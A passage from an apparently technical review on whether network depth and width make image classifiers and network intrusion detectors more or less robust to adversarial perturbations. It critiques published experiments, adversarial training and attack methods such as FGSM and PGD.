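Szegedy and colleagues also tested each classifier on the adversarial images made for the others. Images made for the weakly regularised linear classifier caused error rates of only 2% and 4% in the two deeper networks. The linear classifier misclassified 29% and 38% of the images made for the deeper networks, though it would have misclassified some of them without the perturbations. An attacker with only a linear classifier trained for the same task would therefore have done badly against the deeper networks.

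Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, argued that classifiers are fragile when they are too inflexible for their task. In one of their examples, images of two by two pixels contain either a vertical or a horizontal line. All pixels are slightly brighter (by 0.05) in the vertical images and slightly darker in the horizontal ones. A linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly, but only by total brightness, so a perturbation with an L2 size of 0.1 changes its output. A quadratic classifier can detect the direction of the line by multiplying neighbouring pixels, and a perturbation must have a size of about 0.71 to fool it.

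Flexibility helped less consistently on real images. When Fawzi and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the digit 4 from the digit 5, the average perturbation needed rose from 0.08 for a linear classifier to 0.19 for a quadratic one and 0.24 for a cubic one. On photographs of aeroplanes and cars, the averages were 0.04, 0.03 and 0.04.

One experiment measured the smallest perturbation, relative to the size of the image, that changed the answer of convolutional networks with one, two and three layers trained on CIFAR-10. Robustness rose considerably from one layer to two and hardly at all from two to three. The number of channels made almost no difference in a one-layer network. Two much deeper ImageNet classifiers, VGG-16 and VGG-19, were equally fragile, and perturbations of about 0.3% of the image's size changed their answers.

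To make the comparison fair, Fawzi and colleagues stopped training early where necessary, so that all three small networks had an error rate of about 35%. But this may have left the networks with different amounts of training, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues later found that prolonged training made networks more vulnerable. A deeper network that reached 35% quickly could therefore look more robust because it had trained for less time. Each added layer also included a pooling step, which summarises neighbouring values, so the networks differed in more than depth.

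### Depth within families of image classifiers

Larger comparisons use families of published designs, such as the ResNets, whose members share a type of building block but differ in depth. Su, Zhang and colleagues (*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, 2018) used 1,000 photographs to attack 18 ImageNet classifiers from seven families. With a many-step version of FGSM, they searched for the smallest L-infinity budget that changed a model's answer to a randomly chosen wrong class. Within the ResNets (50 to 152 layers), the Inception networks (22 to 96 layers) and the DenseNets (121 to 169 layers), fooling the deeper models took slightly larger perturbations.

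The pattern across families was the reverse. The eight-layer AlexNet was the most robust of the 18, and the newer, deeper and more accurate models were mostly easier to fool. Su and colleagues fitted a line through the six models with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness:

$$\text{distortion} = 0.062 + 0.029\,\ln(1 - \text{accuracy})$$

On this line, AlexNet, with an accuracy of 56.9%, withstands changes of up to about 0.038 per pixel value. The 152-layer ResNet, at 77.8%, withstands about 0.018, and NASNet, at 82.7%, about 0.011. The trend was similar on just the 327 photographs that all 18 models classified correctly.

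The families differ in their building blocks, accuracy and input size as well as their depth, so depth may not be the reason that deeper networks look more fragile when all these models are plotted together. One small MobileNet, with about 1.5 million parameters and an accuracy of only 59%, was still among the easiest to fool. Su and colleagues concluded that the type of architecture matters more than its size.

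In *RobustART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) controlled for differences in training by training 49 ImageNet models from 15 families under matched settings. In most families, including the ResNets, larger models were more robust. In some lightweight families, size made no consistent difference, and in the EfficientNets, larger models were less robust to L-infinity attacks. Tang and colleagues suggested that this was because the larger EfficientNets also take larger images.

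They then looked at depth separately, using three supernets, which are large networks trained so that smaller ones can be taken from them. They drew 50 smaller networks from each supernet while holding the other design choices fixed. They found that more layers in the last stage improved robustness, but called the effect of total depth "ambiguous".

The differences between undefended networks matter only at very small budgets. Tang and colleagues ranked the image transformer ViT-B/16 among their five most robust models. They counted an attack as successful if any of several methods worked. By that measure, ViT-B/16 withstood 22% of attacks at a budget of half a brightness step out of 255, but only 0.06% at two steps.

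### Intrusion detectors with one to five hidden layers

The clearest evidence for the depth claim comes from network security. In 2025, elShehaby and Matrawy trained their five intrusion detectors on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset of simulated network activity. They also trained five neural networks with the same hidden layers on MNIST and attacked all ten with FGSM. In the table, recall is the share of malicious traffic that a detector catches. The parameter counts are for the intrusion detectors and follow from the layer widths.

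| Hidden layers | Parameters | Recall at 0.06 | Recall at 0.08 | Recall at 0.1 | MNIST accuracy, clean | MNIST accuracy at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,121 | 0.998 | 0.933 | 0.700 | 0.883 | 0.353 |
| 2 | 13,505 | 0.978 | 0.885 | 0.533 | 0.889 | 0.425 |
| 3 | 30,017 | 0.956 | 0.431 | 0.285 | 0.874 | 0.479 |
| 4 | 145,217 | 0.954 | 0.539 | 0.325 | 0.907 | 0.501 |
| 5 | 153,409 | 0.592 | 0.246 | 0.000 | 0.895 | 0.451 |

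Without an attack, every detector had a recall of at least 0.999, so the extra layers brought no visible benefit. At an attack budget of 0.1, the detector with one hidden layer caught 70% of malicious traffic and the one with five caught none. The five-layer detector's overall accuracy was still 0.800, because about four fifths of the traffic was harmless and the detector labelled all of that traffic correctly.

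The fall in recall from 0.700 to 0 exaggerates the difference in robustness, because recall drops steeply once the perturbation budget is large enough. The budgets that would reduce each detector's recall to 0.70 are closer together. Interpolating between the measured values gives budgets of 0.100, 0.091, 0.070, 0.072 and 0.053 for one to five hidden layers, so the deepest detector tolerates about half as large a perturbation as the shallowest. This difference is substantial, but much smaller than the exponential loss that compounding growth would suggest.

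elShehaby and Matrawy's own figures don't fit well with their claim that added parameters expand the attack surface. From three hidden layers to four, the number of parameters rises almost fivefold, and recall under attack goes up slightly. From four to five, the number rises by less than 6%, and recall at 0.1 falls from 0.325 to zero. With one network per depth, either step could owe something to chance in training, but parameter count is clearly a poor predictor here.

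Width also changes with depth, since only the two deepest networks have the 512-unit layer. A better experiment would compare a network of five 64-unit layers with two single-layer networks, one with 64 units and one with 272. The first would match the deep network's width, and the second would match its parameter count of 21,761. If the deep network were easier to fool than both across several training runs of each, neither width nor parameter count alone would explain the result.

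### The MNIST comparison and input dimension

On MNIST, the deeper networks did better at the largest budget. Accuracy rose from 0.353 with one hidden layer to 0.501 with four, then fell to 0.451 with five. At a budget of 0.04, deeper networks generally did slightly worse, with accuracy of 0.764 for the shallowest and 0.734 for the deepest. elShehaby and Matrawy concluded that depth makes little difference on image data.

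These five networks were unusually poor classifiers, with error rates of 9% to 13% on clean inputs. Szegedy and colleagues' networks with two hidden layers had error rates below 2%, and even their weakly regularised linear classifier, at 7.4%, did better than all five. Since training affects how vulnerable a network is, the result may not apply to well-trained networks of the same shapes.

elShehaby and Matrawy explain the difference between the two datasets by input dimension. An MNIST image has 784 values, so in their view even a shallow network is already easy to attack, and extra layers add little. The traffic data has only 78 features, which protects a shallow detector until additional layers make it more complex.

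There is good evidence that networks with more inputs are more vulnerable. By the square-root rule that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derived, increasing the inputs from 78 to 784 makes a network about 3.2 times as vulnerable to an L-infinity attack. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compared image datasets built to isolate the effect of resolution. As resolution rose from 64 to 400, the average squared change in the adversarial images fell about 15-fold on one dataset and about sixfold on another, so the typical change per pixel fell by factors of roughly 4 and 2.4.

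These results don't show that depth matters more when there are few inputs. In the square-root theorem, depth has no effect at any input size. The deeper MNIST networks also did better than the shallow one, whose accuracy of 0.353 left plenty of room for them to do worse. The two datasets differ in much more than dimension, since MNIST has ten classes and the traffic data has two. The traffic features are standardised, so a budget of 0.1 means a tenth of a feature's standard deviation, while on MNIST it usually means a tenth of the full brightness range. Training detectors of every depth on different numbers of features from the same traffic would be a better test.

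### The larger study of intrusion detectors

elShehaby and Matrawy ran experiments of this kind in 2026, on a corrected version of the dataset. They varied the number of features from 12 to 123, used three activation functions (ReLU, tanh and ELU, a smoother relative of the ReLU), and trained with and without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. They then applied FGSM, BIM and PGD at several budgets, for about 2,200 configurations in total.

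Average attack success rose with depth for all three attacks and all three activation functions. This answers the objection that the trend in the earlier study might be limited to single-step attacks. Attacks also generally succeeded more often as the number of features grew, though at some budgets the detectors with 12 features were easier to fool than those with 30. Dropout made little difference. elShehaby and Matrawy's explanation by input dimension would predict that the effect of depth weakens as features are added, but they do not say whether it did.

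The many configurations provide less independent evidence about depth than they appear to. Five depths, six feature sets, three activation functions and two dropout settings make 180 combinations. If each combination was trained once, the remaining variety comes only from attacking the same networks in different ways. All the networks use the same five sequences of layer widths and the same dataset, so any peculiarity of the 512-unit layer or of this traffic affects every average.

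The attack success rate may also be a poor measure of evasion, the threat elShehaby and Matrawy set out to study. The clean precision, recall and accuracy imply that only about 6% of the test traffic was malicious. If they perturbed all the test traffic, a detector that missed every malicious flow but raised no false alarms would have an attack success rate of only about 6%. Recall, which they used in 2025, does not have this problem.

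They also report that the deeper detectors' probability for the correct class fell less under attack, and conclude that deep detectors make confident mistakes. But an attack that changes the answer has to push that probability to 0.5 or below, which is a large drop for a confident detector. The small drops therefore cannot come from successful attacks, and probably come from inputs that the attack barely affected.

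The final comparison was between an undefended ReLU detector with one hidden layer and 30 features, and adversarially trained detectors with four and five hidden layers that used all the features. At a budget of 0.5, attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time against the shallow detector, more than 50% and 60% of the time against the deeper ReLU detectors, and nearly always against the deeper detectors with tanh or ELU.

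The result may help someone choose between these detectors, but it does not isolate the effect of depth. The deeper detectors have about four times as many features, and the attacker may change each one by the same amount, so the perturbation can be about twice as long in the L2 norm. The result also depends on the budget used in adversarial training, because a network trained against small perturbations can still fail against one of half a standard deviation. Comparing a shallow, adversarially trained detector with 30 features to a deep one with the same features would show how much each choice contributed. Depth may even have helped the defence, since *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) found that deeper image classifiers gained more robustness from adversarial training.

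### Perturbed features and real traffic

A photograph with slightly altered pixels is still a photograph, but a list of altered traffic features may not describe any possible traffic. For example, a flow's total size equals its number of packets times their average size. An attack that treats these features as independent can raise the number and average size of the packets while lowering the total. Other features use zeros and ones to record categories such as the protocol, so a value of 0.1 has no meaning.

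elShehaby and Matrawy defend their approach in the 2025 paper by pointing out that any change to real traffic ends up as a change to the features. This justifies one kind of conclusion. If no feature change within the budget fools a detector, then no real traffic within the budget can fool it either. The reverse does not follow, because a detector may be vulnerable only to combinations of features that no traffic can produce. The finding that deeper detectors are easier to fool relies on the reverse inference. Their additional weaknesses might all lie in impossible directions.

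In the 2026 paper they acknowledge that gradient attacks are hardly practical against intrusion detectors. They cite earlier work that found no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade one, and they consider blind changes, made without any knowledge of the model, more realistic. They present this as a further argument for a defence that adds no overhead. But their ranking of shallow and deep detectors therefore needs testing against blind changes to real traffic.

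### How a weak attack can reverse a comparison

Suppose a shallow network and a deep one are equally fragile, so that for 80% of inputs, each network has some perturbation within the budget that causes an error. If an attack finds such a perturbation for 90% of these inputs in the shallow network but only half of them in the deep one, robust accuracy appears to be 28% for the shallow network and 60% for the deep one. If the attack instead succeeds more often on the deep network, the shallow one appears more robust.

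A single-step attack such as FGSM can make deep networks look more robust than they are if their gradients change more along the step. In Su and colleagues' tests, FGSM produced a chosen wrong class less than 3% of the time, and a larger budget made it less successful. A larger budget can only give an attacker more options, so the decline came from the attack method. With ten smaller steps, the same kind of attack worked very well on all 18 models. elShehaby and Matrawy used only FGSM on their MNIST networks, so the deeper networks' better results at a budget of 0.1 could have the same cause.

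Gradient masking can make shallow networks look more robust than they are. The shallow detector that elShehaby and Matrawy prefer uses ReLUs, and they attribute the advantage of ReLUs to masking. If an inactive unit's weighted sum is −0.1 and the attacker can raise it by 0.3, the attacker can switch the unit on, but the gradient at the starting point doesn't show what effect that would have. Part of the measured robustness may therefore disappear under an attack that doesn't rely on that gradient to find such changes. Masking by ReLUs cannot explain the whole depth trend, because attack success also rose with depth in the tanh and ELU networks.

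An attack can only overestimate robustness, so the recalls measured in the 2025 comparison are upper limits. A stronger attack at the same budget could lower the one-layer detector's recall of 0.700 and narrow the gap between the two detectors. The five-layer detector's recall is already zero, because FGSM found a successful perturbation for every malicious flow.

Score ranges also differ between networks, so a fixed lead in score is harder to reach in some than in others. In one test, Su and colleagues required the wrong class's score to lead by 40. Attacks on one of the MobileNets almost never succeeded, although that network was among the easiest to fool. Measuring the smallest perturbation that changes the answer avoids this problem.

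Running PGD for many steps from several random starting points, and counting the worst result for each input, can expose an unreliable attack. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, did this with 20 steps and three starting points. He also found that the loss rose similarly and the gradient was similarly steady during attacks on networks with substantially different robust accuracies. How the loss and gradient behave during an attack is therefore weak evidence about robustness. Arguments that deep networks offer "richer gradient pathways" are also weak evidence unless direct measurements support them.

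AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, includes methods other than PGD, such as a black-box attack that needs only the network's outputs. According to *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), it lowered almost all the published robustness figures in a large study. If a black-box attack succeeds where PGD fails, the gradients were misleading. Croce and colleagues also ask for attacks designed around each defence, because new defences could be tuned to resist AutoAttack.

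Transferring adversarial inputs between networks of different depths is a check for gradient masking that takes less computation. Su and colleagues found that, with a large perturbation budget of 0.3, attacks on one ResNet, DenseNet or VGG network also fooled members of the same family with different depths nearly 100% of the time. If inputs made for a deep tanh detector fooled a shallow ReLU detector that had withstood PGD, the shallow detector's apparent robustness would have come at least partly from gradient masking.

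Robustness rankings have reversed when the attack changed. Tang and colleagues found that image transformers were more robust than ResNets under AutoAttack but less robust under FGSM. Among the EfficientNets, larger models were less robust to PGD in the L-infinity norm but more robust in the L1 and L2 norms. A depth comparison that uses one attack in one norm may therefore not hold for another attack or norm.

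### The depth claim for undefended networks

Among undefended image classifiers of the same family, most of the larger comparisons found that deeper or larger models were slightly more robust to attack, or that depth had no clear effect. The exceptions include Kent's plain convolutional networks, which became more vulnerable as he added layers, and the EfficientNets, whose input images get larger as the model grows.

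The intrusion detectors are a counterexample on one dataset. Attack success rose with depth under three gradient attacks and with three activation functions, and the deepest 2025 detector clearly failed at a budget where FGSM left the shallowest one mostly intact. Since every detector was almost perfect on clean traffic, a shallow one is a sensible choice for this task. The experiments do not show that the number of layers caused the difference, or that the ranking would hold for perturbations possible in real traffic.

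## Depth in networks trained to resist attack

Among undefended networks, differences in robustness matter only at very small perturbation budgets. With adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, a CIFAR-10 network can still classify about half of the test images correctly when an attacker may change every pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. A defender needs to know whether extra layers help or hurt such a network.

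### Why resisting attacks can take a larger network

An adversarially trained network has to give the right answer throughout a small neighbourhood of each training input, not just at the input. Mądry and colleagues argued that this can require a more complicated decision boundary.

A small example shows why. Suppose two points of one class lie at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and a point of another class lies at (2, −0.5). A horizontal line at height −0.25 separates them. If an attacker may move each coordinate by up to 0.9, each point becomes a square with sides of 1.8. The three squares do not overlap, so a perfectly robust classifier exists, but it can't be linear. The third square reaches up to 0.4 in the gap between the other two, which reach down to −0.9, and no straight line can pass between them. Two hidden ReLU units are enough to solve the problem, with the score

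$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - x_1) - 1$$

This score is positive when the first coordinate is more than 1 away from 2, which is true everywhere in the first two squares and nowhere in the third. The example shows why a robust classifier may need more capacity than an accurate one, but not whether an already deep network should get more layers or wider ones.

Mądry and colleagues tested the idea by changing width. On MNIST, they started with a tiny convolutional network, with layers of two filters, four filters and 64 hidden units, and kept doubling its size. On CIFAR-10, they compared a ResNet with a version ten times as wide. Networks with more capacity reached a lower loss on the adversarial examples used in training. When trained against PGD, the smallest networks gave every image the same class, although ordinary training could make them accurate.

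The loss function explains this collapse. A network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 10%, whatever the image, has a loss of about 2.3, and no attack can raise it. If an attack lowers a fragile network's probability for the correct class to 1%, its loss is 4.6. Ignoring the image can therefore give a lower loss when a network is too small to be both accurate and stable.

Attacks computed on other networks were also less successful against larger networks, which is evidence against the claim about size when attackers lack the target's weights. But none of these experiments varied the number of layers.

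### From 152 layers to 638

In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille trained ResNets of different depths on ImageNet. They used only attacked images, with each pixel changed by at most 16 brightness levels, and tested the networks with a 2,000-step PGD attack.

| Layers | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 152 | 62.1% | 42.2% |
| 200 | 63.5% | 43.8% |
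| 338 | 65.4% | 44.6% |
| 518 | 66.7% | 46.2% |
| 638 | 67.2% | 46.7% |

With ordinary training, accuracy on clean images levelled off beyond 200 layers, and going from 152 layers to 338 added only 0.5 points. With adversarial training, the same increase in depth added 2.4 points of robust accuracy, and the gains continued up to 638 layers. Xie and Yuille concluded that networks usually considered deep are still shallow for adversarial training.

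The individual steps in the table are small. Changing only the batch size moved the 152-layer network's robust accuracy between 41.9% and 43.3%, so the 0.8-point difference between 200 and 338 layers could easily come from the training settings. The total rise of 4.5 points is harder to explain that way. Extra layers also add parameters, and without an equally large but wider network for comparison, the experiment can't show that adding depth works better than adding width.

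The attack also aimed at one wrong class, chosen at random from 999. Such an attack is easier to resist than one that succeeds by producing any wrong class, so these figures are not comparable with those for CIFAR-10.

The training method mattered more than depth. When Xie and Yuille trained the 152-layer network on a mixture of clean and attacked images, its robust accuracy was 20.9%. Leaving out the clean images raised it to 39.2%, four times the gain from quadrupling the depth. They traced most of the problem to batch normalisation, which was using one set of averages for both kinds of images. Keeping separate averages for each kind gave 38.3% with the clean images still included.

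A weaker attack would have hidden this problem. Against ten-step PGD, the network trained on the mixture scored 56.2%, while the one trained only on attacked images scored 52.5%.

### Which part of the network gets the layers

Huang, Wang and colleagues found that the position of the extra layers matters (*Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, 2021). They started from WRN-34-10, a 34-layer ResNet with ten times the usual number of channels. It has three stages of five residual blocks each. At the start of the second and third stages, the image's height and width halve and the number of channels doubles.

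They gave each stage one, three, five, seven or nine blocks and trained all 125 combinations adversarially on CIFAR-10. Some networks with more than 80 million parameters were less robust under 20 steps of PGD than some with about 20 million. Among the networks with about 20 million parameters, robust accuracy varied by roughly 6 percentage points.

The five most robust networks each had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the third. It used about half the parameters of the standard WRN-34-10, which ranked 45th. When Hanxun Huang and colleagues changed one stage at a time, removing blocks from the last stage improved robustness, but removing them from either of the first two stages reduced it. Removing the last stage entirely reduced robustness by about 2 points.

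The more robust network is also deeper than the standard one, with 17 blocks instead of 15, so this result is not evidence against depth. The deeper network has fewer parameters because blocks differ greatly in size. With 160, 320 and 640 channels in the three stages, a typical block has about 0.5 million parameters in the first stage, 1.8 million in the second and 7.4 million in the third. At this width, a network can exceed 80 million parameters only if it has nine blocks in the last stage. The networks with 80 million and 20 million parameters therefore differ mainly in the size of their last stages.

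The search also used only one attack. Hanxun Huang and colleagues later compared a standard network with a redesigned one of similar size with a narrower last stage. After standard adversarial training, the redesigned network led by 2.3 points under PGD but only 0.9 under AutoAttack. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, it led by about 1.6 points under both. The advantage of a light last stage seems real, but the exact ranking of the 125 networks may depend on the attack.

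Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. They showed that an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a network with random weights grows exponentially with depth, and took this as a sign that deeper and wider networks are less robust. Like the product bound, this bound ignores whether each layer stretches the same directions as the layer before it. In their measurements, narrowing the first stage reduced the gain up to the end of that stage but not across the whole network.

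The measured gain also rose from block to block within a stage and fell at the start of the next one. Part of that fall comes from the measure, which sums the absolute changes in all activations. Each new stage has half as many activations as the one before, so the total would halve even if the average change stayed the same.

### Depth against width at a fixed cost

A designer with limited computing power has to make a network's layers narrower in order to add more of them. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied this choice in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, as part of a project in which they trained more than 1,200 networks and repeated each experiment several times.

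They first varied depth and width separately, testing 343 combinations of depths and 512 of widths. Neither depth nor width correlated substantially with robust accuracy, even though the depths ranged from 16 to 70 layers. The distribution of depth and width among the stages mattered more. The best networks had a narrower last stage, with about half as many blocks as each of the first two. This agrees with the 2021 search.

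Then they held the number of arithmetic operations fixed and changed the balance between depth and width, which they measured as

$$r = \frac{\text{total blocks}}{\text{total blocks} + \text{total widening factors}}$$

The widening factor of a stage is its number of channels relative to a standard narrow network. The ratio $r$ is the total number of blocks divided by the sum of that number and the widening factors of all stages. Robust accuracy rose with $r$ up to about 0.7 and then dropped rapidly. The networks commonly used for adversarial training are much wider for their depth than this optimum. WRN-28-10 has 12 blocks and widening factors that add up to 30, so $r$ is 12/(12 + 30), or 0.29. For WRN-70-16, $r$ is 0.41. The value 0.7 is meaningful only for this family of networks, because it depends on the units for width.

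One of their networks has 35 blocks and widening factors of 5, 7 and 3 in its three stages. It was more robust than WRN-70-16, which has 33 blocks and a factor of 16 in every stage, and it used about a fourteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the operations. Since the two are almost equally deep, the improvement came from making the layers narrower and moving blocks out of the last stage, which means that much of WRN-70-16's width did not add robustness under this training method.

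The two studies seem to disagree about depth because they measured network size differently. Hanxun Huang and colleagues kept the width fixed in their search and plotted robustness against the number of parameters, which depends mostly on the size of the last stage. Shihua Huang and colleagues counted operations. A block in the last stage has 16 times as many parameters as a block in the first, but it processes a sixteenth as many image positions, so both take about the same number of operations. Moving a block from the last stage to the first removes almost 7 million parameters and leaves the operations and the depth unchanged. Both studies therefore support using many layers with a light last stage.

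The rapid drop beyond 0.7 shows that depth is useful only up to a point here. The drop is consistent with Kumano and colleagues' theory of early adversarial training, in which deep and narrow networks lose a larger share of their capacity.

The design of the blocks affected robustness more than the size of the network. Going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 increased the parameters from 36.5 million to 267 million but added only 1.4 points of robust accuracy under CW, a gradient attack that uses a different loss. Rearranging the convolutions and connections inside the larger network's blocks added 3.3 points while keeping its size nearly the same.

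### What a fixed training recipe hides

A network that does badly after adversarial training may be incapable of doing better, or the training settings may not suit it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, separated these explanations for width. They wrote the training objective for one input as

$$L(x) + \lambda\Big(\max_{x'} L(x') - L(x)\Big)$$

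where $x'$ ranges over all inputs within the budget. The first term rewards accuracy on the clean input. The second penalises the damage an attacker can do, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, the clean losses cancel and the objective is the one that Mądry and colleagues used. TRADES replaces the second term with a measure of how far an attack can change the predicted probabilities.

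Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer networks of different widths with TRADES on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD. They also introduced a metric called perturbation stability, the share of images for which the attack does not change the network's prediction, right or wrong.

| Widening factor | λ | Clean accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% |
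| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% |

At the usual setting of 6, the widest network was slightly less robust than the network half its width. The best setting rose with width, from 9 for the narrowest network to 12 for the middle one and 18 for the widest. When each network used its best setting, the widest was the most robust.

The effect was larger for standard adversarial training. At $\lambda = 1$, the networks with factors of 5 and 10 reached 50.9% and 50.1%. With the best settings tried, they reached 54.4% and 55.8%, so tuning put the network with a factor of 10 ahead.

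Wu and colleagues concluded from the falling stability that wider networks are more vulnerable, but their figures for TRADES support a weaker conclusion. At $\lambda = 6$, the share of all images given a wrong but stable answer fell from 21.5% in the narrowest network to 13.1% in the widest. This drop was larger than the fall in stability, because the share given a correct and stable answer rose. A network can therefore lose stability by making fewer mistakes. Under standard adversarial training at $\lambda = 1$, however, attacks overturned a larger share of the wider networks' correct answers.

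They also proved that, for very wide networks whose weights stay close to their initial values, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is at most of the order of $\sqrt{mH}$, where $m$ is the width and $H$ the depth. Quadrupling the depth only doubles this bound, so it grows much more slowly than exponentially. Because it is only an upper bound, the gradients themselves may not grow with width or depth. In measurements taken during training, however, they were larger in the wider networks.

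Researchers often tune $\lambda$ on a small network and reuse the value on large ones to save computation. Trying six settings on the widest network took 192 hours of GPU time. Wu and colleagues proposed a faster method that adjusts $\lambda$ during training to keep the two terms of the objective in the proportion that worked best for a small network. It matched the result of the six-setting search in 50 hours, including the tuning of the small network.

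Their finding also weakens comparisons of depth. The searches by both groups named Huang used the same training strength for networks of very different sizes. Some of the large networks that did poorly in 2021 might have done better with a stronger penalty. Hanxun Huang and colleagues presented their lighter last stage as an alternative to stronger regularisation. These searches measured how well each network did under one training recipe, which may be well below the best it could do.

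The length of training causes a similar problem. During adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images often peaks and then falls while the loss on the training images keeps improving. For a 34-layer network with a widening factor of 12, Hanxun Huang and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 53.1% at the best point in training and 49.9% at the end. This gap is larger than their redesigned network's advantage over the standard one.

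### Does size make overfitting to attacks worse?

Depth could also hurt through this kind of overfitting, since a large network might learn to resist attacks on its training images but not on new ones. Theorists study the risk with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can match random labels of +1 and −1. A family that matches them easily can also memorise its training data. The adversarial version uses each model's loss after the worst perturbation within the budget.

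Earlier upper bounds on the difference between adversarial and ordinary complexity grew with depth and width. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) derives a bound that depends on how fast the loss can rise as an input moves away from a training example, and not explicitly on depth or width. In the paper's classification experiments, the difference did not grow sharply as networks became deeper or wider.

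The result removes one theoretical reason to expect deep networks to overfit to attacks, but it does not guarantee that they generalise well. Depth can still matter if it makes the loss rise faster. A related bound in the paper, on the error on new data, requires a budget that shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/n}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples and $n$ is the number of dimensions in the data. For MNIST, with 60,000 images of 784 pixels, that factor is about 0.99, so even a large dataset hardly tightens the bound.

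### How much came from data and computation

The highest robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 have come from large networks, but much of the progress came from extra training data. Wu and colleagues reached 54.7% under AutoAttack with a 34-layer network trained on the standard dataset. A 28-layer network with the same widening factor reached 60.0% when trained with additional unlabelled images. Doubling that network's width, which roughly quadruples its parameters, added 1.8 points.

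Hanxun Huang and colleagues found a similar effect with the architecture held fixed. Their standard 34-layer network reached 51.8% accuracy under AutoAttack when trained with TRADES, and 61.0% with a related method that adds 500,000 images. The methods differ somewhat, so the extra data may not account for the whole 9-point gain, but no change of depth or width in these studies produced a gain nearly as large at comparable network sizes.

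Better training methods added less, but still more than most changes in size. Shihua Huang and colleagues list four methods that other researchers had applied to WRN-28-10 with the same 500,000 extra images, with results from 59.5% to 62.8%. Their own network, which had a better design and 19 million parameters, reached 63.7% with these images and ranked seventh on the RobustBench leaderboard on 20 December 2022. It came close to the six entries above it, which used WRN-70-16 or the 106-layer WRN-106-16 and had at least 250 million more parameters each.

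Computation limits how far anyone can test the effect of depth. Every PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training against a ten-step attack takes about 11 times as much computation as ordinary training. Xie and Yuille used 30 steps, so training their 638-layer network took very roughly 130 times as much computation as ordinary training of a 152-layer network.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examines how far scaling can improve robustness. It combines scaling laws, which extrapolate from smaller training runs to larger ones, with an evaluation by people. Human judgments matter because an attack may change a small image so much that it no longer clearly shows its original class. For example, if people could not recognise 5% of the attacked images, a network that agreed with them on every image would have a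 robust accuracy of about 95%, and further scaling could not meaningfully improve it.

### What added layers change

Robust accuracy can rise because a network classifies more clean images correctly or because attacks overturn fewer of its correct answers. The attack success rate measures only the second effect and can be estimated from the published clean and robust accuracies.

| Change | Attack success rate before | After |
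|---|---|---|
| Depth from 152 to 638 layers, ImageNet | 32.0% | 30.5% |
| Parameters from 1 to 68 million through width, CIFAR-10 | 36.9% | 37.2% |
| Widening factor from 1 to 10, TRADES | 37.3% | 36.2% |
| Widening factor from 1 to 10, standard adversarial training | 37.9% | 41.5% |
| λ from 6 to 18, TRADES, widening factor 10 | 36.2% | 31.4% |
| 500,000 extra images and a related training method | 38.7% | 32.5% |

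The rows use different attacks and budgets, so only the change within each row is meaningful. The second row shows networks that Hanxun Huang and colleagues built by scaling their design with a narrow last stage. Robust accuracy rose from 50.9% to 55.4%, but clean accuracy rose in nearly the same proportion, from 80.6% to 88.1%.

The claim that depth makes networks easier to fool did not hold in the ImageNet experiment. Networks with four times as many layers gave more correct answers under attack, mostly because they classified clean images better; the attack success rate fell by only 1.5 points. Extra data and a stronger penalty did more to protect correct answers from attack, although the stronger penalty also lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points.

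The CIFAR-10 searches suggest only that extra layers help in the early stages of a residual network and can hurt in the last one. All this evidence comes from image classifiers with residual connections. elShehaby and Matrawy studied intrusion detectors, but they compared deep, adversarially trained networks with a shallow, undefended one, so the effect of depth on adversarially trained detectors remains unknown.

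## Experiments that limit growth between layers

Perturbations can grow through a network without causing its errors. To test whether growth is the cause, an experimenter can lower a network's gain while keeping its depth and clean accuracy fixed, then attack it again. If growth makes the network vulnerable, its robust accuracy should rise. For the test to work, the gain must fall relative to the margin, and the attack must be strong enough to find most adversarial inputs both before and after the change.

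### Constraining the weight matrices

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, also called its spectral norm. Each layer then has a gain of at most 1, and so does a ReLU network built from such layers.

The division also shrinks directions that were not growing. A matrix with singular values of 2 and 0.5 ends up with 1 and 0.25. If the weaker directions of ten such layers align, the layers shrink a signal along them to about a millionth of its original size, and the network practically loses the information that signal carried about the input. An orthogonal matrix avoids this because all its singular values are 1. It rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, and it satisfies $W^\top W = I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

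Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, used this property as a training penalty:

$$R(W) = \frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W - I\|^2$$

The entries of $W^\top W$ are the dot products of the columns of $W$, so the penalty is zero when every column has length 1 and is at a right angle to the others. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Minimising it fully after every training step would take too long, so Cisse and colleagues take a single step:

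$$W \leftarrow (1+\beta)W - \beta\, W W^\top W$$

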